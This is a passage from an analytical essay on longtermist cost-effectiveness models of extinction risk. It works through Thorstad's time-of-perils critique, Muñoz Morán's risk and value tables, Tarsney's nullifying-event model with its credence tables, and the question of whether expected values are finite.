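| 1% | 2.0v | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 20v | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 200v | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3.0v | 0.1v |

Thorstad compares this to someone with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, it makes sense to put everything into surviving it. If it lasts a year, survival is hopeless and the person would do better to enjoy the time left. The formula also implies that, for a dangerous period of N centuries, a fractional cut in risk is worth most when the risk is about 1/N per century, or 20% for five centuries. Above that level, higher risk estimates reduce the value of the cut.

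Uncertainty about a constant risk can make the estimated risk fall over time, as it does in a time of perils, without making a cut in this century's risk more valuable. Suppose an analyst believes the risk is constant and considers every value from 0% to 100% equally likely. The chance of surviving n centuries is then 1/(n + 1). The risk is one half in the first century and one third in the second for those who survive the first, and it keeps falling because survival is evidence that the true rate is low. The chance of surviving a billion years is one in ten million, vastly higher than under a known risk of even 1% per century. Yet cutting this century's risk by a tenth is still worth only 0.1v, because that is its value at every possible constant rate. For the cut to be worth more, the world itself has to go from dangerous to safe, and not only the analyst's estimate of it.

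### Twenty combinations of risk and growth

Muñoz Morán extended the model for Rethink Priorities by replacing centuries with years and combining four paths of risk with five paths of value. Value grows in four of the five, along a linear, quadratic, cubic or logistic path. On the logistic path, it grows almost exponentially and then levels off at a cap. The four risk paths are constant risk, exponentially falling risk, a time of perils and two "great filters". A great filter is a period of high risk followed by a safer period, and a time of perils is the case with one filter.

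The table gives the value of reducing extinction risk by one ten-thousandth of its existing level for five years. The unit is one year of the world at today's value.

| Path of risk | Constant value | Linear | Quadratic | Cubic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.003 | 0.025 | 0.34 | 180 |
| Time of perils | 0.009 | 0.9 | 182 | 54,600 | 8,620 |
| Two great filters | 0.007 | 0.7 | 147 | 44,100 | 6,990 |
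| Exponentially falling | 0.0005 | 0.003 | 0.033 | 0.56 | 203 |

The top left entry agrees with the simple formula, in which f × v for each of five years gives 0.0005. Changing only the risk assumption, from constant risk to a time of perils, multiplies this entry by 18. Changing only the value assumption, from constant value to cubic growth, multiplies it by about 700. Making both changes gives the largest entry, which is about 110 million times as big as the first because humanity survives long enough for the growth to matter.

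The fall in risk in this table is also fairly mild. After the dangerous century, the risk is 0.01% per year, or about 1% per century, so humanity lasts another 10,000 years on average. Its chance of lasting another million years is less than one in 10⁴³. Anyone who believes in a billion-year future would reject this assumption and get larger values, even without growth.

A second great filter reduces the value by just under a fifth, so the case for reducing risk doesn't depend on this being the last dangerous period, as long as humanity has a good chance of surviving the next one. Exponentially falling risk barely improves on constant risk, because the risk falls too slowly in these runs. Muñoz Morán warns that the figures for falling risk can mislead, since they depend on how far ahead the calculation runs. Under constant risk, logistic growth yields much more value than cubic growth, presumably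 because it delivers most of its value before extinction becomes likely.

A forecast's end date needs testing as much as its risk rates do. In Muñoz Morán's worked example, where halving the risk for five years was worth 28.6 years, the annual risk is 0.2229% for the first century. This compounds to a one-in-five chance of extinction over the century, although the text at one point calls it a one-in-five chance of survival. Removing only the example's end date of 10,000 years raises the value of halving the risk to about 45 years.

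Muñoz Morán also varies how long the reduction in risk lasts, from one year to 2,000. In a time of perils with constant value, a reduction that lasts 50 years is worth 50 times as much as one that lasts a year. But a 500-year reduction is worth only 2.3 times as much as a 50-year one, because most of the danger is over after the first century. With two great filters, extending the reduction to 2,000 years adds more value, since it is still in effect when the second filter arrives. Muñoz Morán suspects that effects rarely last beyond 50 years. Under that limit, the values in the full set of results still range from 0.0001 to 546,000 years.

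### Reasons to expect risk to fall

Extinction risk was presumably low for most of human history, or humanity would not have lasted hundreds of thousands of years. If it is high now, it has already changed once, so it is strange to treat a constant rate as the neutral assumption. It is also bold to assume a permanent risk of 20% per century, which implies that humanity has about a one in 70,000 chance of surviving another 5,000 years. But rejecting constant risk doesn't show that risk will fall. It might stay high, or rise further as technology advances.

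How extinction risk changes over time depends partly on where the risk comes from. Sittler contrasts two pictures. In the first, a few causes, such as great-power war and pandemics, account for most of the danger. A civilisation that survives for 100,000 years has almost certainly dealt with them, so its later risk must be low. In the second, based on Nick Bostrom's urn metaphor, humanity never runs out of new technologies to invent, and any of them might be fatal. Even if new technologies add a risk of only one in a million per century, the chance of lasting a billion years is less than one in 20,000.

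The number of important technologies that are possible may be finite. If humanity eventually develops them all and survives, new technologies will stop adding extinction risk. Sittler points out that this could still be a long way off, and that if it takes 500 technologies, each with an independent 1% risk of extinction, the chance of getting there is about 0.7%. That chance depends at least as much on the number of dangerous technologies still to come as on the danger of any one of them, and nobody has a good way to estimate that number.

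Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad replies that they don't explain why wisdom would grow quickly or how it would reduce risk so much. He uses unity as an example. If a country with 5% of the world's population started to care about everyone instead of only its own citizens, the number of people it protects would rise twentyfold. The fall in risk from 20% to 0.01% is 2,000-fold. The comparison is loose because a twentyfold increase in concern could in principle reduce risk by more or less than a factor of 20. Still, given the size of the gap, those who expect gradual political progress to be enough need to show why.

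Leopold Aschenbrenner makes a more detailed argument, adapting an idea from environmental economics. In his model, consumption raises extinction risk and spending on safety lowers it. As people grow richer, they benefit less from extra consumption and would lose more from extinction, so it makes sense to move workers and research into safety. If the benefit of extra consumption falls fast enough, and consumption does not raise risk much faster than safety spending lowers it, the best allocation drives risk towards zero. Risk rises at first and then falls, as some economists think pollution does in growing economies.

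Thorstad considers this among the best arguments for a time of perils, but he has two main doubts. First, the risks that worry people most, such as AI and engineered pathogens, come from new technology rather than consumption, and safety research can create dangerous technology too. A system that can deflect asteroids away from Earth can also deflect them towards it, which is why Ord opposes developing one now. Second, he doubts the model's assumption that society spends the right amount on safety, because each country would prefer others to pay and most of the people who would benefit haven't been born.

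Space settlement is the remaining suggestion. If ten settlements each independently had a 10% chance of being destroyed in a century, the chance of losing all ten would be one in ten billion. A single danger that could reach all of them would matter far more. Thorstad argues that misaligned AI or a deliberately spread pathogen could follow people to Mars, and that it will take many millennia to establish settlements far enough apart to be safe from these. Settlement protects well against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the natural risk for the next century at about one in 10,000, compared with one in six for all existential risk.

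### What advanced AI would have to do

The argument that matters most for AI forecasts is that AI itself will end the dangerous period. In 2022 Thorstad claimed only that arguments that do not appeal to AI are too weak, and in his 2023 paper he set the AI argument aside as too large for one article. His criticism therefore does not address the reason many AI safety researchers would give first for expecting that period to end.

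Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice* (2023) examines that reason. In the version it considers, misaligned AI is the main danger now, and aligned AI (AI that reliably does what people want) reduces risk to a very low level and keeps it there. The case depends on four broad claims: that risk is high and reducible, that aligned AI would make it persistently low, that the resulting future would be long and good, and that such a future has overwhelming moral weight. The paper splits these claims into 18 premises.

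The second claim requires more than building an aligned system. Some group has to build it before a pandemic or a war destroys humanity, and people have to use it to reduce extinction risk. The system, or the institutions that rely on it, must then stop anyone from deploying a misaligned rival and also deal with dangers unrelated to AI. One proposal is to use automated surveillance to detect attempts to build weapons that could cause extinction. Another is for a single authority to manage all such risks with AI's help. Either arrangement would have to keep working throughout the safe period, and either might lead to a permanent repressive government, which itself counts as an existential catastrophe.

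Ord estimates a roughly 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI in the next century, about 3% from engineered pandemics and about 3% from unforeseen risks created by human activity. If aligned AI removed the first risk but left the other two at a combined 6% per century, cutting this century's 16% risk by a tenth would be worth about 0.27v. To reach the 0.01% in the earlier example, AI would have to remove practically all risk from human activity, since Ord's estimate for natural risk is already that high.

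Rethink Priorities lists several ways this hope could fail. AI might make people richer without making them safer. It might advance dangerous biological research faster than it improves defences, or political obstacles might prevent anyone from using it to reduce risk. Humanity might also survive this period but not a later one. A long future might not be good, for example if it contained enormous numbers of suffering animals.

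The organisation considers a low credence in this whole story reasonable, possibly below 1%, but it does not assign probabilities to the premises and accepts that some may be unnecessary. Others are far more confident, including one researcher it quotes who puts the chance of reaching a robustly safe state above 50%. In the example with 20% risk now and 0.01% later, the one-tenth cut is worth 100v at a 50% credence and 2.1v at 1%. This difference is large, a factor of about 48, but much smaller than the factor of 2,000 between the two paths.

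### How small a credence is enough

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues that the time of perils doesn't have to be likely to make reducing risk very valuable. Even a 1% credence in extremely high stakes makes the stakes high on average, so showing that the arguments for the time of perils are inconclusive doesn't show that reducing risk has only modest value. The numbers above support this point, since at 1% credence the value is already 21 times what it would be under constant risk.

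Thorstad replies in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025) that nobody is entitled to assume the 1% probability without an argument. In the version that produces the largest values, risk is now 10–20% per century, falls by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and then stays low without exception for a million years or more. He doesn't find it obvious that this combination deserves a probability of 1%, or even 10⁻⁵. He argues that people can invent endless stories about the far future, such as one in which everyone is tied up and made to listen to Christmas carols forever, and that most of these stories must have tiny probabilities because they contradict each other.

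Chappell answered that he finds a time of perils far more credible than the carols, and that his 1% was an illustration for readers who share something like his starting view. His main point, about how expected value works, is correct, and so is Thorstad's point that the number needs support. They still disagree about a probability. If risk falls to 0.01% next century, that scenario dominates at a credence of 1% and is irrelevant at 10⁻⁵. The break-even point is one in 2,000, so the analyst has to decide whether the probability is above or below that.

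Stronger versions of the hypothesis, in which later risk is lower, can matter even at a much smaller credence. If the later risk were one in 100 million per century, the one-tenth cut would be worth 2 million v, and a credence of one in a million would add 2v. Thorstad accepts that a one-in-a-million chance of a strong version gives astronomical value on many assumptions. He answers that longtermists must also allow for many other doubts, such as those about future population and moral theory, and that each allowance removes some zeros from the total.

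How quickly credence falls as the assumed later risk gets lower therefore matters more than any single credence. Each tenfold reduction in later risk makes a cut in present risk ten times as valuable. If the analyst finds each tenfold step only half as plausible as the last, the lowest levels of later risk supply nearly all the expected value, and the estimate depends on the lowest level included. But if each step is 100 times less plausible, the highest levels supply nearly all of it. An estimate that includes a time of perils should give credences for several levels of later risk, because readers can't see from a single level how quickly credence falls.

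### Catastrophes averted or only postponed

All these models assume that if a project prevents extinction this century, humanity then faces the same later risks as if it had survived by luck. Some critics reject this, arguing that most of the probability removed from early extinction goes to futures that are only slightly better, such as extinction a few years later, and hardly any goes to futures of astronomical value.

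Suppose there are 101 possible futures, worth 0, 9, 99 and so on up to 10¹⁰⁰ − 1. If a project moves all the probability from the first future to the second, it adds at most 9 units of value, however large the average value of all the futures is. The measured effects of ordinary projects, such as those in global health, seem to fade within decades or centuries, which is evidence for expecting something like this in practice.

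One reply is that the chance of reaching the year 3000 is the chance of surviving this year, times the chance of surviving next year if we survive this one, and so on. A project that raises the chance of surviving this year therefore raises the chance of reaching 3000 by the same proportion, unless it also makes some later year more dangerous. It would be odd if every such project added just enough later danger to cancel its own benefit. Similarly, a doctor who prevents a death at birth adds decades to a life, even though birth takes up only a tiny part of it.

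The critics accept that removing a sudden risk to the universe would be enormously valuable, but think it would be correspondingly hard and that postponing a danger is much easier than removing it. They sometimes model the fading effect with an exponential function of the future's value. The scale chosen for that function determines the result in advance. If the scale is one life, the effect on a future of 10⁵² lives is practically zero, but if the scale is 10⁵² lives, more than a third of the effect remains. An analyst cannot infer from global health which scale to use for extinction.

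The sensible part of the objection can go into the model as a single number. Let q be the fraction of averted extinctions after which humanity really does reach the safe period, and suppose that the rest only postpone extinction into the next century. In the example with 20% risk now and 0.01% later, the one-tenth cut is worth

0.02 × [q × 10,000v + (1 − q) × v]

This is 200v if q is 100% and 20v if q is 10%. For it to be no better than under constant risk, q would have to be about one in 2,500.

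Such a low q is hard to believe for an asteroid, since deflecting one doesn't make the next more likely to hit. It is easier to believe for a rule that keeps one company from releasing a dangerous AI system when a competitor can release a similar one two years later. Even then, the delay might give researchers time to make the second system safe. Each project's estimate needs its own value of q, based on what would happen to the danger after the project first stopped it.

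## Testing how long the effects of an action last

Even preventing an extinction eventually stops making a difference. Suppose a project saves humanity from a pandemic in 2090, and an unrelated war wipes humanity out 50,000 years later. From then on, the world is the same as it would have been if the project had failed, so the project's benefit is limited to those 50,000 years. Anyone who multiplies a reduction in risk by the value of the future is assuming something about when such a war will happen, usually without saying so.

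In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Christian Tarsney builds a model around the assumption about how long an action's effects last. He compares spending $1 million on public health in poor countries with spending it on work to prevent an existential catastrophe, such as research on pandemics. Which option is better depends heavily on the yearly rate of later events that would make the prevention work irrelevant.

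### Nullifying events

Tarsney calls these later events exogenous nullifying events. "Exogenous" means only that their probability doesn't depend on which option the funder picks, so a war within a civilisation still counts. A nullifying event can be negative or positive. A new roof on a village hall stops making a difference if the hall burns down, which is a negative event, or once the council would have replaced the old roof anyway, which is a positive one. In Tarsney's example, the goal is for an intelligent civilisation to exist somewhere within reach of Earth. A later extinction would be a negative event. A positive event would be another intelligent species evolving after humanity died out, or aliens arriving and settling the region.

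Muñoz Morán's 50-year limit describes how long a project lasts, but the project's effects can last much longer. A treaty that lapses after 20 years can still make a difference for a million years if, while in force, it stopped a war that would have killed everyone.

Tarsney uses r for the combined rate of positive and negative events per year. The chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt), and the average wait is 1/r years, or 10,000 years if r is 0.0001. He is fairly confident that r is below 0.01 but can't say how far below. He thinks replacement by another species or by aliens adds at most one in a million per year to r. For catastrophes, the most pessimistic academic estimate he knows of is the astronomer Martin Rees's 50% for this century, or about 0.7% per year. Most others imply at least 0.01% per year. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism (Tarsney, 2020)*, a forum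 discussion of an earlier draft, MichaelA (2021) points out that Rees was writing about "our present civilisation", which could collapse without humanity dying out.

### The cubic growth model

Tarsney's main model assumes that humanity eventually settles other stars. The expected value of the long-term option, L, is

EV(L) = p × ∫ (v_e + v_s × n((t − t_l)s)) × e^(−rt) dt

The integral adds up the value of every year from t = 0, which is 1,000 years from now, to a final date, t_f. Tarsney counts no benefit before t = 0. He measures value in valons. One valon is 10,000 years of healthy life, roughly what $1 million buys in public health at $3,000 per life saved and 30 healthy years per life. The long-term option therefore has the higher expected value if EV(L) is above 1.

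| Input | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Increase in the chance that a civilisation exists at year 0 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| v_e | Value on Earth per year | 600,000 valons |
| v_s | Value per settled star per year | 30,000 valons |
| t_l | Year when settlement starts | 0 |
| s | Speed of settlement | A tenth of the speed of light |
| n(x) | Number of stars within x light years of Earth | 200 billion within 130,000 light years, then far sparser |
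| t_f | Year when the last stars burn out | 10¹⁴ |

The bracket gives the value of having a civilisation in year t. Earth contributes a constant v_e each year. The settled region is a sphere that grows at speed s, so its radius is (t − t_l)s and the number of stars in it grows with the cube of time. It holds about 92 stars after 1,000 years and about 92,000 after 10,000 years. Multiplying by e^(−rt) accounts for the chance that a nullifying event has already happened, and multiplying by p gives the part of the value attributable to the $1 million.

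To get p, Tarsney assumes that humanity could raise its chance of surviving the next 1,000 years by one percentage point if it did nothing else in that time. Five billion people working 2,000 hours a year would put in 10¹⁶ hours over the 1,000 years. A million dollars pays for about 20,000 hours, or two trillionths of the total, so p is 1% of that, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He considers this far too pessimistic, and it is far below other estimates. Greaves and MacAskill's figures for AI imply that $1 million cuts the risk by 10⁻⁸, 500,000 times as much.

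The assumed speed of settlement is more generous. Tarsney admits that at the speed of the space probe Voyager 1, the model would be almost the same as one without settlement unless r were very small. The starting date of settlement hardly matters. A delay of 500 years lowers the break-even value of r only from 0.000135 to 0.000133, according to a footnote in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*.

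### How the result changes with r

With these inputs, the long-term option is better only if r is below about 0.000135 per year, or 1.3% per century. Ord's estimate of one in six for this century's existential risk is equivalent to about 0.0018 per year. If r consisted only of that risk, it would have to fall about 14-fold and stay that low for the long-term option to be better. Tarsney thinks 0.000135 is towards the high end of plausible long-term rates, but he doesn't rule out higher ones.

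| r per year | EV(L) in valons | Years until 99% of the value has accrued |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0000012 | 542 |
| 0.001 | 0.00034 | 10,000 |
| 0.000135 | 1 | 74,000 |
| 0.0001 | 3.3 | 100,000 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 33,200 | 1 million |
| 10⁻⁶ | 47 million | 5.6 million |
| 10⁻⁸ | 449 billion | 1 billion |
| 10⁻⁹ | 4.4 × 10¹⁵ | 10 billion |

Between 0.0001 and 10⁻⁵, a tenfold fall in r raises the result ten-thousandfold. The difference made by the project lasts ten times as long, and in ten times as long the settlers get ten times as far in each of three dimensions, which gives them a thousand times as many stars. While settlement stays inside the Milky Way, Tarsney's inputs reduce to

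EV(L) ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ / r + 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ / r⁴

The first term is the value on Earth, and the second is the value from other stars. Earth contributes more only if r is above about 0.003. In that range, nullifying events come too soon for settlement to matter much, and reducing r tenfold increases the result only about tenfold.

The fourth-power pattern temporarily fails when settlers reach the edge of the Milky Way after 1.3 million years, because the stars beyond are about 76,000 times sparser. Lowering r from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁸ therefore raises the result about 9,500-fold, rather than the 100-million-fold increase the formula would give. When r is below 10⁻⁸, other galaxies supply most of the value and the pattern returns.

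The fourth power also makes the break-even rate insensitive to the other inputs. If p were a thousand times smaller, the break-even value of r would fall only by a factor of 5.6, to 0.000024. A thousandfold error in p would invalidate most cost-effectiveness estimates, but here it matters less than a tenfold error in r.

The dates in the last column bear on a more general objection from Schwitzgebel, who argues in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism* that nobody can justifiably believe that an action available now will have a non-negligible positive influence a billion or more years ahead. He may be right, but the long-term option doesn't need such an influence to win. At r = 10⁻⁶ it is worth 47 million valons, and 99% of that value arrives within 5.6 million years. Tarsney suspects that people should be longtermists on a scale of thousands or millions of years, not billions.

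### What space settlement does to the tail share

Suppose that r is 10⁻⁵ and the project succeeds, so that the difference it makes lasts 100,000 years on average. If humanity stays on Earth, 37% of the expected value comes after year 100,000, compared with 98% if it settles space.

The change is bigger when the cut-off is set by probability. In the luckiest 1% of cases, no nullifying event happens for at least 460,000 years. These cases account for about 6% of the expected value without settlement and 51% with it. Each waiting time has the same probability in both versions, but with settlement, the value of an outcome grows with the fourth power of the waiting time, so a civilisation that lasts five times as long is worth 625 times as much.

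Adding space settlement to a model therefore both raises the total and makes the estimate depend on unusually long survival, even if r is known exactly.

### A future confined to Earth

Tarsney's steady-state model leaves out the stars. Value on Earth stays at today's level until the planet becomes uninhabitable, which he puts at 500 million years from now:

EV(L) = p × v_e × ∫ e^(−rt) dt

The long-term option now wins only if r is below about 0.000000012 per year, or roughly one in 800,000 per century. Tarsney calls this extremely demanding, because the chance that another intelligent species evolves on Earth might exceed that limit even if there were no risk of catastrophe. Even if r were zero, the option would be worth only 6 valons.

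Much of this apparently strong evidence that the case for the long term depends on space comes from the tiny value of p. In the steady-state model, the break-even rate rises in proportion to both p and v_e. When Tarsney tries a p of 10⁻¹⁰ and a hundred times as much value on Earth, the break-even rate rises to about 0.006 per year. Greaves and MacAskill's p of 10⁻⁸ gives the same rate without any increase in value. This rate is about 45% per century, which is close to Rees's figure. The case for the long-term option therefore hardly depends on space settlement if Greaves and MacAskill are right about what money can do, but it almost certainly does if Tarsney's deliberately low figure is right.

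If p is large enough, preventing extinction can beat public health spending even without counting the far future. In a critique of Tarsney's draft, Friedman, Woodworth and Lonsberry (2022) point out that extinction soon would also kill everyone now alive. Seven billion people with 40 years left each would lose 280 billion years of life (Friedman et al. mistakenly write 28 billion), or 28 million valons. Preventing that beats public health if $1 million cuts the risk by more than about one in 28 million. Tarsney mentions an estimate by Benjamin Todd of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that implies a cut of one in 10 million, which is above that threshold.

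### Space Opera and Dyson Spheres

The 30,000 valons per star come from Tarsney's "Space Opera" scenario, in which people much like us live on planets much like Earth and an average star supports 300 million of them. In his "Dyson Spheres" scenario, structures around each star capture its energy to run computers that simulate minds. Bostrom estimated that an average star could then support the equivalent of 10²⁵ happy human lives at a time. Tarsney converts this to 10²⁰ valons per year. Dividing by 10,000 gives 10²¹, but the tenfold difference does not change his conclusions.

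Moving from Space Opera to Dyson Spheres multiplies the value of each star by about 3 × 10¹⁵. Even at r = 0.01, the highest rate Tarsney considers plausible, the long-term option would then be worth about 110 million valons instead of 0.0000012. If the Dyson Spheres value is right, how often nullifying events occur hardly matters to the choice. An analyst who uses that value has to defend the claim that simulated minds would have experiences that matter morally, since the whole value per star depends on it.

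### Averaging over r, the models and the value per star

Nobody knows r, and putting a best guess into the formula can give a very wrong answer. Suppose that r is equally likely to be 0.001 or 10⁻⁶ in the cubic growth model. At the average rate, about 0.0005, the long-term option is worth 0.005 valons and loses. But the average of its values at the two rates is about 24 million valons. Almost all of that comes from the lower rate, and the long-term option would break even with a credence of just one in 47 million in that rate.

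In the previous section's constant-risk model, cutting this century's risk by a given fraction was worth the same at every rate, so uncertainty about the rate added no value. Tarsney sets p separately from r, so low rates do add value here. Averaging over an unknown constant r again has the same effect as a rate that falls over time.

Tarsney doesn't assign a full probability distribution to each input, because the result would be extremely sensitive to tails that he would have to guess. Instead he sets minimum credences that he thinks a reasonable person should have:

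- one in 1,000 that humanity settles space
- one in 1,000 that r is 10⁻⁶ or lower, if it does
- one in 100 that settlement moves at 80% of the speed of light or faster, if it does
- one in a million that each star is worth at least the Dyson Spheres value, if it does

All the remaining probability goes to pessimistic assumptions, including r = 0.001 and no settlement. The table gives the minimum expected value that follows.

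| Favourable assumptions included | Joint credence | Minimum EV(L) in valons |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement | 10⁻³ | 0.000012 |
| Settlement, high speed | 10⁻⁵ | 0.000014 |
| Settlement, low r | 10⁻⁶ | 47 |
| Settlement, Dyson Spheres | 10⁻⁹ | 1,110 |
| Settlement, low r, Dyson Spheres | 10⁻¹² | 158 billion |
| All four | 10⁻¹⁴ | 160 billion |

According to the Global Priorities Institute's summary of the paper, the long-term option is worth over a hundred billion times as much as public health if we assume settlement, low r and Dyson Spheres.

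### The credences that carry the result

Nearly all of the long-term option's 160 billion valons come from a joint credence of one in a trillion in worlds with both rare nullifying events and Dyson Spheres. Removing the assumption that nullifying events are rare leaves about 6,800 valons, and removing Dyson Spheres instead leaves 48. The long-term option still wins in either case, and loses only if the analyst removes both assumptions, which leaves 0.000014 valons. Removing them one at a time would therefore make the preference for the long-term option look more robust than it is.

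These credences are about what kind of world we live in, but the $1 million also has to make the difference, and the probability of that, p, is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. The chance that the money makes the difference and r is low is 2 × 10⁻²⁰, and the chance that it makes the difference and the world has Dyson Spheres is 2 × 10⁻²³. Tarsney suggests measuring this kind of dependence by removing the best and worst outcomes, up to some probability at each end, and finding how much probability must be removed before the preferred option changes. On his pessimistic inputs, the amount could be 10⁻¹⁸ or less. It could be 10⁻⁸ or more if p is 10⁻⁷ and settlement, fast travel, rich stars and a very low r are each more likely than not.

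The small size of the grant partly explains why p is so small. A funder with a million times as much money could raise p to about 2 × 10⁻⁸ if returns were constant. But spending more would not change the one-in-a-million credence that humanity will settle space and that nullifying events will be rare.

Tarsney concludes that the case for the long-term option is robust for someone who maximises expected value and doesn't mind relying on minuscule probabilities. For anyone who rejects fanaticism, the case depends on plausible but disputed facts. In the forum discussion, another commenter, jackmalde, thought the conclusion depended on tiny probabilities once Tarsney allowed for uncertainty, while MichaelA replied that reasonable inputs could support it without them. The model's results support MichaelA's view. At 50% credence in settlement and 50% in r = 10⁻⁵, with Space Opera values, the long-term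 option is worth at least 8,300 valons, and the only tiny probability left is p.

Those credences are a matter of judgement. One reviewer of the paper told Tarsney that the probabilities for Dyson Spheres and very fast travel might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Tarsney thinks this is overconfident, since both seem physically possible, but accepts that he can't prove it. At 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, these scenarios would add nothing, and the decision would depend entirely on the credence in settlement with a low r.

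### A rate that changes

Tarsney keeps r constant partly for simplicity and partly because he believes this counts against the long-term option. His model starts 1,000 years from now, when any time of perils may be over. MichaelA suggests that lasting safety from existential risk could enter the model as an r that falls towards zero. Even a late fall would have a large effect. If r is 0.001 for the first 10,000 years and 10⁻⁶ afterwards, the long-term option is worth about 2,200 valons, compared with 0.0003 if r stays at 0.001.

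But assuming a constant rate is cautious only if the true rate doesn't rise. If r is 10⁻⁶ for 100,000 years and then rises to 0.001, perhaps because expanding settlements start fighting each other, the value drops from 47 million valons to about 1,300. A low rate in the early centuries of settlement is weak evidence about the rate a million years later, when most of the value would arrive.

### The first thousand years

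Friedman and colleagues object that r applies only after year 0, so the model seems to assume that effects persist for the 1,000 years before then. Strictly, p covers those years, since it is the change in the chance that a civilisation exists at the end of them. But Tarsney bases p on a guess about what all of humanity could achieve, not on what might undo the work during that time.

As a rough correction, suppose the project averts extinction now, but each of the next ten centuries brings a 50% chance of extinction from something else. Only one success in 1,024 then lasts until year 0. Dividing Tarsney's p by 1,024 lowers the break-even rate in the cubic growth model from 0.000135 to 0.000024. In the steady-state model, the long-term option then can't win at any r, because even r = 0 gives only about 0.006 valons.

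<br>

Friedman and colleagues also argue that an effect can fade without any nullifying event. Someone might teach a generation of leaders how to calm a nuclear crisis, and their successors might never learn it. If the goal is to prevent extinction, this fading limits how many catastrophes the training can prevent, so it belongs in p. If the goal is a better institution or a change in values, fading directly undoes the result, so it belongs in r. Tarsney accepts that r may be much higher for such goals and takes this as a reason to favour preventing existential catastrophes over reforming institutions.

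### Harm and negative value

Since p is a difference between two probabilities, it can be negative. In the forum discussion, MichaelStJules gives the example of AI safety work that speeds up dangerous AI more than it makes AI safe. When p is this small, a slight error in either probability can change its sign. If a grant has a 10⁻¹² chance of preventing extinction and a 9.8 × 10⁻¹³ chance of causing it, the difference is Tarsney's 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Raising the chance of causing extinction by 3% makes the grant harmful on balance, and the astronomical numbers in the model then increase the expected harm.

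The value per star can also be negative. Tarsney's minimum credences work only if the average value per star, across all cases below the Dyson Spheres value, is at least zero. Friedman and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify, because those cases include futures in which settlers take factory farming to other planets or run vast numbers of simulated minds that suffer. A chance of about 3 in 10¹⁶ that stars are worth −10²⁰ valons each would cancel the whole Space Opera value.

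This objection seems to me stronger than its authors allow.

They doubt that it changes the paper's conclusion, since vast good futures are probably more likely than vast bad ones. But the 160 billion valons come from a one-in-a-million credence in good Dyson Spheres. A credence of 0.9 in a million in equally bad ones would reduce the total to about 16 billion, and a credence of 1.1 in a million would make it about −16 billion. In reply to a related worry, Tarsney says that good and bad futures are unlikely to balance almost exactly. That is a reason to think the total isn't near zero, but it doesn't show whether the total is positive or negative.

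### One goal, and inputs that move together

Tarsney models a single yes-or-no goal, the existence of a civilisation. He recognises that AI research might improve both the chance of survival and survivors' quality of life, but he expects one effect to be so much larger that the other can be ignored. Friedman and colleagues reply that AI safety may be a matter of degree, so that slightly safer AI makes the future slightly better. That benefit doesn't depend on a tiny chance of averting extinction, but it still has to last.

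The goal in Tarsney's model needs to be redefined for AI, because an AI that replaced humanity and spread through the galaxy could count as an intelligent civilisation, and the replacement would then not count as a loss. The analyst could instead define the goal as a civilisation that humans would endorse, and estimate a new r for it. A powerful misaligned AI might be very hard to dislodge, which would make r low and preventing its takeover more valuable. Good values might be much easier to lose, which would make r high. jackmalde objects that Tarsney gives little argument for treating institutions as short-lived, and cites Greaves and MacAskill's suggestion that surveillance and AI-controlled armies could keep a world government in power indefinitely.

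The joint credences in the table also assume that the favourable inputs are independent or tend to occur together. They might instead be less likely to occur together, if the technology needed for Dyson Spheres also makes catastrophes more common. If this made a low r a thousand times less likely in Dyson Spheres worlds, the estimate would fall from 158 billion valons to about 158 million, which is still far more than public health offers. Dependence between the inputs can therefore change the estimate enormously without changing the decision, whereas a small change in the chance of harm can reverse the decision.

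## Checking whether the expected value is finite

Tarsney avoided assigning a full probability distribution to r, the yearly rate of nullifying events. An analyst who does assign one may get an infinite expected value, even though each rate in the distribution would give a finite one on its own. The analyst has to check the formula for this, because any finite set of simulated draws has a finite average.

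### An infinite average from finite parts

Suppose the hazard rate r is constant but unknown. A common choice for an unknown positive rate is the gamma distribution with shape a and rate parameter b. Its density is proportional to r^(a−1) × e^(−br), and its mean is a/b.

If r were known, the chance of surviving t years would be e^(−rt). Multiplying the density by this chance turns e^(−br) into e^(−(b+t)r), so b becomes b + t. The area under the original curve is proportional to 1/b^a, so the change multiplies it by

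average survival to time t = (b/(b + t))^a

With a = 1 and b = 1,000 years, the average hazard rate is 0.1% per year, and the chance of surviving a million years is one in 1,001. If the rate were known to be 0.1%, that chance would be about one in 10⁴³⁴. Nearly all the chance of surviving that long comes from the possibility that the true rate is far below its average.

Expected duration is the area under the survival curve, which is b/(a − 1) years if a is above 1 and infinite if a is 1 or less. At a = 1, the years from 10,000 to 100,000 add roughly 2,300 years to the expected duration, and so does every later tenfold stretch. The expected duration is therefore infinite even though humanity's chance of lasting forever is zero. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) mentions the same possibility for a chance of survival that falls as 1/t. The analyst who considered every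 risk from 0% to 100% per century equally likely also had an infinite expected duration, because ½ + ⅓ + ¼ and so on has no finite sum.

The condition is stricter if value grows over time. If value grows as t³, the expected total is infinite unless a is above 4. At a known rate r, the total is 6/r⁴, so a rate ten times lower makes the total 10,000 times larger. The expected total is therefore finite only if each tenfold step towards zero makes such low rates more than 10,000 times less likely. At a = 4, with the average rate still 0.1%, the chance that r is below 10⁻⁵ is only about one in ten million, but the expected total is still infinite.

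A long safe history doesn't change whether the expected value is finite. If humanity survives another s years, Bayes' rule replaces b with b + s and leaves a unchanged. Only observed catastrophes would raise a, and humanity can't observe its own extinction. The answer therefore depends on the analyst's initial assumptions about rates very close to zero.

An action can have finite expected value even if the expected duration of the future is infinite. As in the constant-risk model, cutting the hazard rate by a fraction f for one year adds f years of expected duration whatever the rate is, so the average across rates is also f years. With cubic growth, the same cut is worth about 6f/r³, which has a finite average if a is above 3. In Tarsney's cubic growth model, p doesn't depend on r, so a must be above 4 for the average to be finite. Below that limit, the result is finite only because his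 model ends at 10¹⁴ years.

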